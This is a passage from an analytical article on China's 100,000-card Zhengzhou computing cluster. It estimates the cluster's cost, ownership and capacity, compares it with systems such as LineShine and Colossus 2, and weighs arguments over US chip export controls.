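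Hygon's revenue was therefore about 10.9 billion yuan in the year to June 2025 and 18.0 billion in the year to June 2026, an increase of 7.1 billion. If the whole increase came from 100,000 Zhengzhou cards, Hygon would have sold them for about 71,000 yuan each.

The real price may well be below 71,000 yuan, because Hygon probably also sold more CPUs and more cards to other customers. Cambricon, a rival with no announced role in Zhengzhou, increased its revenue by 108% in the first half of 2026, as 杨 (2026) reported in *AI算力产业链业绩爆发 交付与电力成为关键变量*, which suggests that demand for Chinese accelerators was rising beyond Zhengzhou. The price could also be higher than 71,000 yuan, because Hygon could have diverted cards from other buyers and some deliveries may fall outside the twelve months.

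Yang Lin, an analyst at Guotai Haitong Securities, told 杨 that in clusters of 100,000 cards, the network, cooling, power supply and cabinets now cost more than the accelerators. The table therefore estimates the total cost as twice that of the cards. The last column gives the rent that would recover this total and cover electricity over five years, at an assumed 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour and a power draw of about 80 megawatts. It leaves out staff, interest and repairs, and assumes that every card is always rented.

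| Assumed price per card | 100,000 cards | Whole cluster | Cards as a share of Hygon's revenue, year to June 2026 | Break-even rent per card-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 yuan | 4 billion | 8 billion | 22% | 2.2 yuan |
| 70,000 yuan | 7 billion | 14 billion | 39% | 3.6 yuan |
| 100,000 yuan | 10 billion | 20 billion | 56% | 5.0 yuan |

If customers rented only half the card-hours, the rents would roughly double. This is why data on paid use would be so valuable.

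Related-party filings suggest that the lower half of the table is more likely. Listed Chinese companies must disclose transactions with related parties, and Hygon (海光信息) told its shareholders in April that these transactions would not make it heavily dependent on those parties. Sugon (中科曙光) made the same statement a week later. Boards use this wording routinely, but it would be odd in a year when one project built by Hygon's largest shareholder took 39% or more of Hygon's sales. The statement would be easier to defend if the cards were cheaper, or if the cluster's buyer had ordered them directly from Hygon.

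Doubling the accelerator cost to cover infrastructure may also give too high a figure. Sugon's cooling affiliate, 曙光数创, sold 414 million yuan of products and services to related parties in 2025 and forecast 300 million for 2026. Even if all 714 million yuan went to Zhengzhou, cooling would cost about 7,100 yuan per card, a tenth of the middle price. For infrastructure to cost as much as the accelerators, the network, power supply and cabinets would have to cost nearly nine times as much as the cooling. However, the affiliate may have sold more equipment directly to the cluster's buyer, and this total might not include those sales.

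The middle estimate of 14 billion yuan could also be too low. If Yang Lin's comparison describes the builder's costs rather than the buyer's, adding a gross margin of 30% raises the estimate to 20 billion yuan. Sugon assumes that margin on its next clusters, and it is close to what the company earns on current ones.

### Who paid for it

Sugon's accounts suggest that it probably did not buy the cluster for itself. The company spent 917 million yuan on buildings, equipment and other long-term assets in 2025, or about 9,000 yuan for each of the cluster's 100,000 cards. Its total assets grew by only 2.3 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to its interim report. A machine worth 8 billion yuan or more should have shown up in these figures, unless Sugon already held much of the hardware as unsold stock at the end of 2025. Someone else probably owns the cluster, which fits Sugon's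 description of itself as the contractor.

Sugon's revenue also doesn't clearly show the sale. In the first quarter, when the first 30,000 cards went into trial operation, the company reported revenue of 3.07 billion yuan, up 486 million from a year earlier. That increase is about 16,000 yuan per card, too little to cover complete systems at any price in the table. Revenue grew faster in the second quarter, by about 35%, but first-half revenue from all of Sugon's business was 7.47 billion yuan, less than the lowest cost estimate for the cluster.

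Sugon may have recorded part of the sale in 2025, or may be waiting until the buyer formally accepts the machine. The buyer could also have paid Hygon for the chips and Sugon only for the rest. Or Sugon may have supplied the system under a lease or a revenue-sharing deal. Later annual reports could help distinguish these explanations, particularly if they break down unfinished contracts.

In the first quarter of 2026, Hygon (海光信息) reported a 68% rise in revenue but a 97% fall in cash from operations, from 2.52 billion yuan to 68 million. Its customers may have been slow to pay, which would be a warning that Hygon was financing part of the boom in domestic computing. Or it may have spent the cash on wafers and memory for later cards, which would suggest that it expected to sell many more chips.

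### The abandoned merger and the supply of cards

In June 2025, Hygon published a plan to take over Sugon through a share swap and raise additional money. The brokerage note *海光信息（688041.SH）2025年半年报点评* (2025) predicted that the deal would create a single chain from processors through servers to rented computing, and speed up the replacement of foreign technology.

Sugon and Hygon dropped their merger plan in December 2025, but this did not visibly interrupt supply, and the first 30,000 cards went into operation less than two months later. Sugon still owned 27.96% of Hygon in February 2026, according to 何. That share of Hygon's 2025 profit is about 710 million yuan, equivalent to a third of Sugon's profit for the year. Sugon therefore benefits from Hygon's card sales even when a competitor builds the server.

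As a separate company, Hygon can sell more freely to those competitors, so Sugon cannot count on getting Hygon's chips first. Sugon also seems to want more suppliers. Its target in the bond filing is for its next cluster design to work with chips from at least three Chinese manufacturers. Having more suppliers would protect Sugon if Hygon ran short of memory or factory capacity, but Sugon's engineers would have to tune hundreds of applications for each additional chip.

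### Idle computing centres and the second system

Chinese cities have built AI computing centres in quick succession, and according to 伯虎财经, investors' main worry was whether anybody would use them. Training needs thousands of closely linked cards, a simulation may need double-precision (FP64) arithmetic, and a company serving a chatbot mainly needs low costs. A centre with unsuitable hardware or poor software can therefore be half idle while users queue elsewhere.

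When Yang asked about overcapacity, Li replied that demand had held up over the past few years and had become very large in 2026 as people started using AI agents. He said that some people exaggerated it, but that for now it was not a bubble. He added that not every customer needs a 100,000-card cluster, and that builders should start from what applications require and what energy is available.

Li sells clusters, but independent figures support his account of the general trend. Liu found that China's daily token use rose more than a thousandfold in two years. In August, 杨 found that the bottlenecks in building AI infrastructure were shifting towards manufacturers' ability to deliver and the supply of electricity, which would be unlikely if there were a general surplus. Neither finding shows that the older regional centres are busy. Large internet companies can serve most of the new tokens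 from their own data centres, and a city's idle cards are of little use to them if it is hard to move their software onto those cards.

The national network could reduce this mismatch by sending jobs to whichever centre suits them. It could also worsen the mismatch for weaker centres, since users free to choose will probably prefer a new site with well-tuned software and staff to help. The Zhengzhou machine could be full in either case, so utilisation figures for the whole network, before and after July, would be needed to show which effect was larger.

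On 10 July, the day it declared the first cluster complete, Sugon agreed to develop and build a second system of 100,000 domestic cards with the AI for Science Institute in Beijing, without waiting for such figures. 赵's report on the agreement gives no site, budget, chip or completion date. Scientific work is likely to be a large part of the plan, given the partner. The second system is also meant to support the full range of number formats.

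Sugon raised the full 8 billion yuan from its bond, which it listed in August, but the money will not pay for this machine. The 3.5 billion set aside for clusters is for developing new products, including 1.4 billion for engineers' pay. That project should take four years. Its goals are groups of 1,024 or more closely linked cards, network ports two to four times as fast, and cooling for single chips that draw up to 3,000 watts. If the second system opens much sooner, it will probably use something close to the Zhengzhou design.

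Sugon's sales forecast is also modest compared with its talk of building many such systems. It expects the new clusters to bring in an average of 5.7 billion yuan a year. At the middle estimate of 140,000 yuan per installed card, that equals the revenue from about 41,000 cards a year, or one Zhengzhou-sized cluster every two and a half years.

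## Comparison with other large systems and the debate over chip export controls

With 100,000 cards, the Zhengzhou cluster has a higher theoretical FP64 speed than any machine on the TOP500 list. But it has only 2 to 4% of the AI computing power of Colossus 2, an American data centre filled with Nvidia chips, and perhaps 1 to 3% of China's total. The cluster is good evidence that a company cut off from US chips can still build a very large scientific machine, but much weaker evidence in the current debate over export controls, which is mostly about how many AI chips China can make or buy.

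### Four machines for comparison

LineShine, in Shenzhen, is the closest of the four to Zhengzhou in purpose, since both run simulations and AI for science. It has no separate accelerators. Its designers, led by Lu Yutong, built matrix units into the ordinary processors so that programs don't have to copy data to and from an accelerator (Sun Yat-sen University, *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking*, 2026). In *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, Dongarra (2026) counts 22,680 nodes, each with two of these processors, called LX2. Neither the LX2's manufacturer nor the BW1000's has been disclosed.

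The largest known site with Huawei's Ascend accelerators is probably VNET Bayin Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. The research group Epoch AI estimates its size mainly from satellite images of its buildings and cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) infers the chip type and only speculatively names ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, as the user. The language-model developer Z.AI may have a larger site. The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* reports that Z.AI has begun operating part of a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips, but the article relies on one unnamed person and does not identify the chips.

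The US Energy Department's Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, is a small machine for the same kind of work as the Zhengzhou cluster. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility reserves half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year for the Genesis Mission, the department's AI-for-science programme, and sells the rest. Colossus 2, in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use it, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

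The table gives theoretical peaks in EFLOPS, or in billions of billions of operations a second where the 8-bit format is INT8.

| System | Purpose | Chips | FP64 | 16-bit | 8-bit | Power | Quality of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhengzhou, April | simulation and AI for science | 60,000 Hygon BW1000 | 1.8 | 15–29 | 29–59 | about 49 MW | calculated from one paper and Sugon's claims; power is a guess |
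| Zhengzhou, July | simulation and AI for science | 100,000 Hygon BW1000 | 3.0 | 24–49 | 49–98 | about 81 MW | as above |
| LineShine | simulation and AI for science | 45,360 LX2 processors | 2.7 | 11 | 40 | 42 MW | good for FP64, which has a public test result; the rest are design figures |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | language models | Huawei Ascend 910C, perhaps 155,000 | none published | 120 | 240 | 221 MW | outside estimate; chip type inferred |
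| Lux | AI for science and simulation | over 4,000 AMD MI355X | 0.32 | 10 | 20 | unpublished | operator's specifications, with a public FP64 test |
| Colossus 2 | language models | about 110,000 Nvidia B200 and 330,000 B300 | 4.8 | 1,100 | 2,200 | 946 MW | chip counts from a securities filing, checked against satellite images |

The 16-bit figures for the last three machines are half their 8-bit figures, the usual ratio. The FP64 figure for Colossus 2 comes from multiplying the number of chips of each type by that type's peak FP64 performance.

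The figures for the Ascend site assume that a 910C reaches about 780 TFLOPS in BF16. If CSET's doubts about that rating are right, the site has half the computing power shown. Estimated chip counts can also change suddenly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on 6 November the group cut its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site by almost half. It had assumed the site held about 100,000 Ascend 910Cs, but now lists about 23,000, along with some other Ascends and nearly 84,000 Nvidia H20s, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to meet US export rules.

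Epoch AI's power estimates are somewhat more reliable, falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). By November, that ranking placed Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, ahead of Colossus 2 at 1,037 megawatts. Another Epoch AI page, apparently newer, puts Colossus 2 back in first place at 1,246 megawatts.

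### Why the order changes with precision

The July cluster has the second-highest FP64 speed in the table, just ahead of LineShine. In 16-bit formats, it is only 20 to 40% as fast as the Ascend site, and LineShine drops to about the level of Lux. The Ascend site has no published FP64 speed.

The order changes because chip designers divide the silicon differently between FP64 and lower-precision arithmetic. An LX2 is four times as fast in FP16 as in FP64. The ratio of BF16 to FP64 speed is 8 to 16 for the BW1000, about 32 for the MI355X, and roughly 1,900 for the B300. The 330,000 B300s in Colossus 2 make up three-quarters of its chips but provide less than a tenth of its FP64 speed. On their own, they would be slower in FP64 than the Zhengzhou cluster was in April.

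The US Department of Energy's next large system could have a higher FP64 peak than Zhengzhou or a much lower one, depending on which Nvidia chip it uses. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes Solstice, a planned machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a family that includes the B200 and the B300. Solstice would have an FP64 peak of 4 EFLOPS with B200s, a third more than Zhengzhou, but 0.13 EFLOPS with B300s unless its users relied on emulation. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, which will house Solstice, describes the project as still in early development.

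Zhengzhou also has a higher peak speed than LineShine, but it might not be faster in a test. LineShine's measured 2.198 EFLOPS was 80% of its peak, and the July cluster would need to reach 73% of its own peak to match that speed. The other machines in the top ten of TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) range from 51% for Aurora to 82% for JUPITER and Japan's Fugaku, with El Capitan at 64%. The April cluster could not have matched LineShine, because its theoretical peak was below LineShine's measured speed.

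For simulations limited by memory bandwidth, the two Chinese machines may be almost equal. Dongarra reports that each LX2 has about 4 terabytes a second of bandwidth from its fastest memory, or about 180,000 terabytes a second for the whole machine. One hundred thousand BW1000s have the same total. Dongarra's report is inconsistent about how much of this memory each processor has, so the bandwidth figure might be for a node with two processors. In that case, Zhengzhou would have twice the bandwidth of the other machine.

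Weather models allow a rough comparison of the machines on real work. LineShine simulates 1.73 years (about 630 days) of the atmosphere per day at 1-kilometre resolution. The SD3 model in Zhengzhou simulated 205.7 days per day at 1.5 kilometres on about a quarter of the July cluster. The finer grid needs 3.4 times the computing, so LineShine did about ten times as much work. But its run probably used most of the machine, and its model needed 62% less computing because neural networks replaced some of the physics. After adjusting for both, the machines perform about equally. The models differ too much for this to rank the machines, but the result fits their similar memory bandwidths better than their 16-bit peaks.

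### The cluster's share of Chinese and world capacity

Estimates of national AI capacity usually count H100-equivalents by peak speed in FP8 or INT8, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The July cluster has about 25,000 to 49,000 H100-equivalents by this measure.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to China, including chips made there, and 72% to the United States. China would therefore have about 2 million H100-equivalents.

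| Compared with | H100-equivalents | Zhengzhou's 100,000 cards as a share |
|---|---|---|
| The world, May 2026 | 20 million | 0.1–0.25% |
| China | about 2 million | 1.2–2.5% |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 2.2–4.4% |
| Huawei's expected chip output in 2026 | 880,000 | 2.8–5.6% |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 123,000 | 20–40% |

Chinese figures give a similar share. Trivium China (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia has 277 EFLOPS of AI computing, roughly 17% of the national total, which implies about 1,600 EFLOPS for the country. If that total is in a 16-bit format, Zhengzhou has 1.5% to 3% of it. Chinese statistics do not always use the same format, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

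Another estimate from Epoch AI puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025. It leaves out smuggled chips, which probably account for much of the difference from the 10% figure. It covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei but does not mention Hygon, so it may also leave out the Zhengzhou cards, though adding them would hardly change the result.

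H100-equivalents don't measure FP64 performance, so they greatly understate Zhengzhou's importance for simulation. The July cluster's peak FP64 performance is more than a quarter of the combined 10.8 EFLOPS peak of the top five machines on TOP500.

### US rules on selling and renting chips

The rules on Nvidia's sales to China have changed repeatedly. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July (Becher, *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, 2026). On 13 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would consider licences for the much faster H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

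Euronews (2026) lists several conditions an exporter must meet. An outside laboratory must confirm each product's performance before shipment, and the US market must have enough chips. China may receive no more than half the quantity made for US customers. The exporter must also establish who the buyer is and how it will use the chips, partly to prevent unauthorised remote access. Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips are excluded.

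Few H200s seem to have reached China in the first months. In February, Nvidia obtained a licence for a small number, subject to inspection in the United States and a 25% duty, but it left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast because it did not know whether Beijing would let the chips in (Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026)). The licence does not help Sugon, which is still on the Entity List.

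A Chinese company can also rent Nvidia chips abroad without importing any. Nobody knows how much computing Chinese companies obtain this way. The essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The top of that range is roughly what would be left if American AI developers rented under half of US cloud providers' capacity, so it is an upper limit rather than a likely value. Even the bottom is at least 13 times the size of the Zhengzhou cluster.

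The US government has now restricted this route. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

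### Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips

China's government has also been limiting purchases of Nvidia chips. Bloomberg (2026) reported in June that officials were discussing a national plan for data centres that would require at least 80% of technology such as AI chips to be domestic. The plan was at an early stage and might change. Both the plan and the Zhengzhou core node are part of the "Six Networks" infrastructure programme.

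Rallies' *U.S. Approves Nvidia’s H200 AI Chip Exports to China with New Rule* reports that Chinese customs authorities told agents to keep H200s out, despite strong demand from Chinese firms. The summary is unsigned and cites three unnamed people, so it is weak evidence, though such a block would explain Nvidia's caution in February.

Local governments also seem to be planning without Nvidia's chips. Trivium China does not think that Inner Mongolia's plan to expand its computing more than tenfold assumes access to them. Projects already in operation account for only 7.46% of the planned investment, so the province is relying on chips that Chinese factories have yet to make.

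This pressure makes it hard to tell why companies buy Chinese chips. *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia's advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026) reports that executives are turning away from Nvidia. They may have found the domestic chips good enough, been unable to buy Nvidia's, or wanted to please the government. At a state-backed site like Zhengzhou, American chips were probably never an option.

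### The argument that controls have failed

The newsletter chinaaidispatch applies this argument to Zhengzhou. It accepts that controls slowed China's access to Nvidia's best chips, but says they "apparently did not slow" its ability to build and deploy alternatives. It calls the cluster one piece of evidence against the belief in Washington that a shortage of computing power would limit China's AI ambitions. It concedes, however, that the machine will not run the most advanced models.

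Chinese manufacturers make a similar case. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a claim from within Huawei that it and other domestic chip firms had largely overcome the US restrictions. Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (2026) reports a more cautious view from Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, who said that a single Ascend chip still lags behind Nvidia's but that Huawei is confident it can compete by joining many of them into large systems.

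Liao's *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment* extends this argument to defend the warnings from Nvidia's chief executive. Liao argues that Western analysts compare chips when they should compare systems, because China can make up for weaker chips with faster links between them, larger shared memory and better software. Nvidia and Huawei would both gain if people believed that controls do not work, though this does not make the argument wrong. Nvidia wants to sell in China, and Huawei wants customers to trust its products.

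Sugon would need between 2.3 and 4.5 million BW1000s to match the estimated peak of Colossus 2 in 8-bit formats. At the assumed 600 watts a card, they would draw roughly 1.8 to 3.7 gigawatts, two to four times as much as Colossus 2. China could perhaps supply that much power, but obtaining that many cards looks much harder.

Better evidence for this side may come from companies that train language models. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. If the claim is true, Meituan used five times as many cards for one model as any developer is known to have used in Zhengzhou. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips in Inner Mongolia, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for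 China AI Data Center* (2026).

### The argument that controls still bind

Epoch AI provides the most detailed figures on the other side. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Somala (2026) uses Huawei to measure China's progress because it is the country's leading designer of AI chips. Somala expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's expected output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

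Chip quality explains part of the gap. The best Ascend of 2026, the 950DT, has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, a chip from 2022. The BW1000 is no faster than the 950DT, even at the upper estimate of its speed. The difference is smaller per dollar, though. Assuming prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, Somala finds that the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A BW1000 at 70,000 yuan, the middle of the price estimates, would come close to both on that measure.

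Memory is the tighter limit on production volume. Somala estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, 750,000 will use a slower kind, and the remaining 510,000 depend on foreign memory stacks that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Somala expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

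Factory capacity is also short. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's most advanced stable production process is running at over 93% of capacity, and concludes that China can build a one-gigawatt data centre much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. Dong Longfei of Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU designer, told China Daily that computing power was in short supply, though his company sells chips and has a commercial interest in saying so.

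Demand for Nvidia's products is perhaps the most convincing evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would equal about a third of China's computing power, or at least 13 Zhengzhou clusters. Buyers would hardly take the legal risk, or pay smugglers, if domestic chips were as good and as easy to get. Epoch AI also describes the software tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

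The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, uses the production gap to argue against selling H200s to China. By its estimate, Chinese factories could not match the computing power of three million H200s before 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so three million would equal more than three times Huawei's expected 2026 output, or 60 to 120 Zhengzhou clusters.

The council also claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That looks wrong, or at least very different from Somala's estimates, which imply that a hundredfold increase would give Huawei almost four times Nvidia's 2026 output. The council must have started from a far lower estimate of Huawei's production, perhaps one that left out chips with foreign parts.

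### How much one cluster can show

Much of the disagreement comes from treating several controls as one. Sugon's Entity List entry was the restriction that applied to it most directly. If the aim was to keep China from building exascale supercomputers, it failed. The Zhengzhou cluster supports this conclusion, but LineShine is stronger evidence because its speed has been measured. The listing may still have delayed China. American scientists had an exascale machine in 2022, but Chinese centres largely stopped publishing results, so the length of any delay can't be worked out from the date of LineShine's debut.

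The claim that controls sped up Chinese substitution is harder to test. Hygon's partnership with AMD predates the blacklisting, so the wish for a Chinese supplier came first. Losing AMD's help and access to American accelerators then left Sugon with little choice but to rely on Hygon. The earlier wish and the controls probably both mattered, but their effects can't be separated by studying a single cluster, because no similar Chinese company kept full access to American chips.

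The Institute for Progress, a US think tank that favours controls, argues that selling more Nvidia chips to China would barely slow the country's shift to domestic chips. Chinese chipmakers cannot meet existing demand, mainly because of controls on chipmaking equipment, and the government can always create more demand by restricting imports. This argument is persuasive for the next year or two, while factories like SMIC's are nearly full, but less so over a decade, because secure orders give companies such as Hygon the money and the reason to invest in designs and software. Zhengzhou's users have already adapted nearly 1,000 applications to the cluster's hardware.

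The cluster is also not evidence that China is catching up in total computing power. Colossus 2 alone grew from 278,000 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents between January and June 2026, adding 17 to 34 times the computing power of the July cluster in five months. But export controls can keep China far behind in total computing power without preventing it from doing what it most wants to do. A weather service does not need a million H100s, and Zhengzhou is large enough for almost any simulation its users have attempted.

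Sugon's second 100,000-card system should be a better test of whether export controls limit China's production, since it will probably have to do without stockpiled foreign memory. If Sugon finishes it in 2027 with Chinese memory and without taking chips from other buyers, the case that controls limit production will look considerably weaker. A long delay or a smaller machine would strengthen that case.
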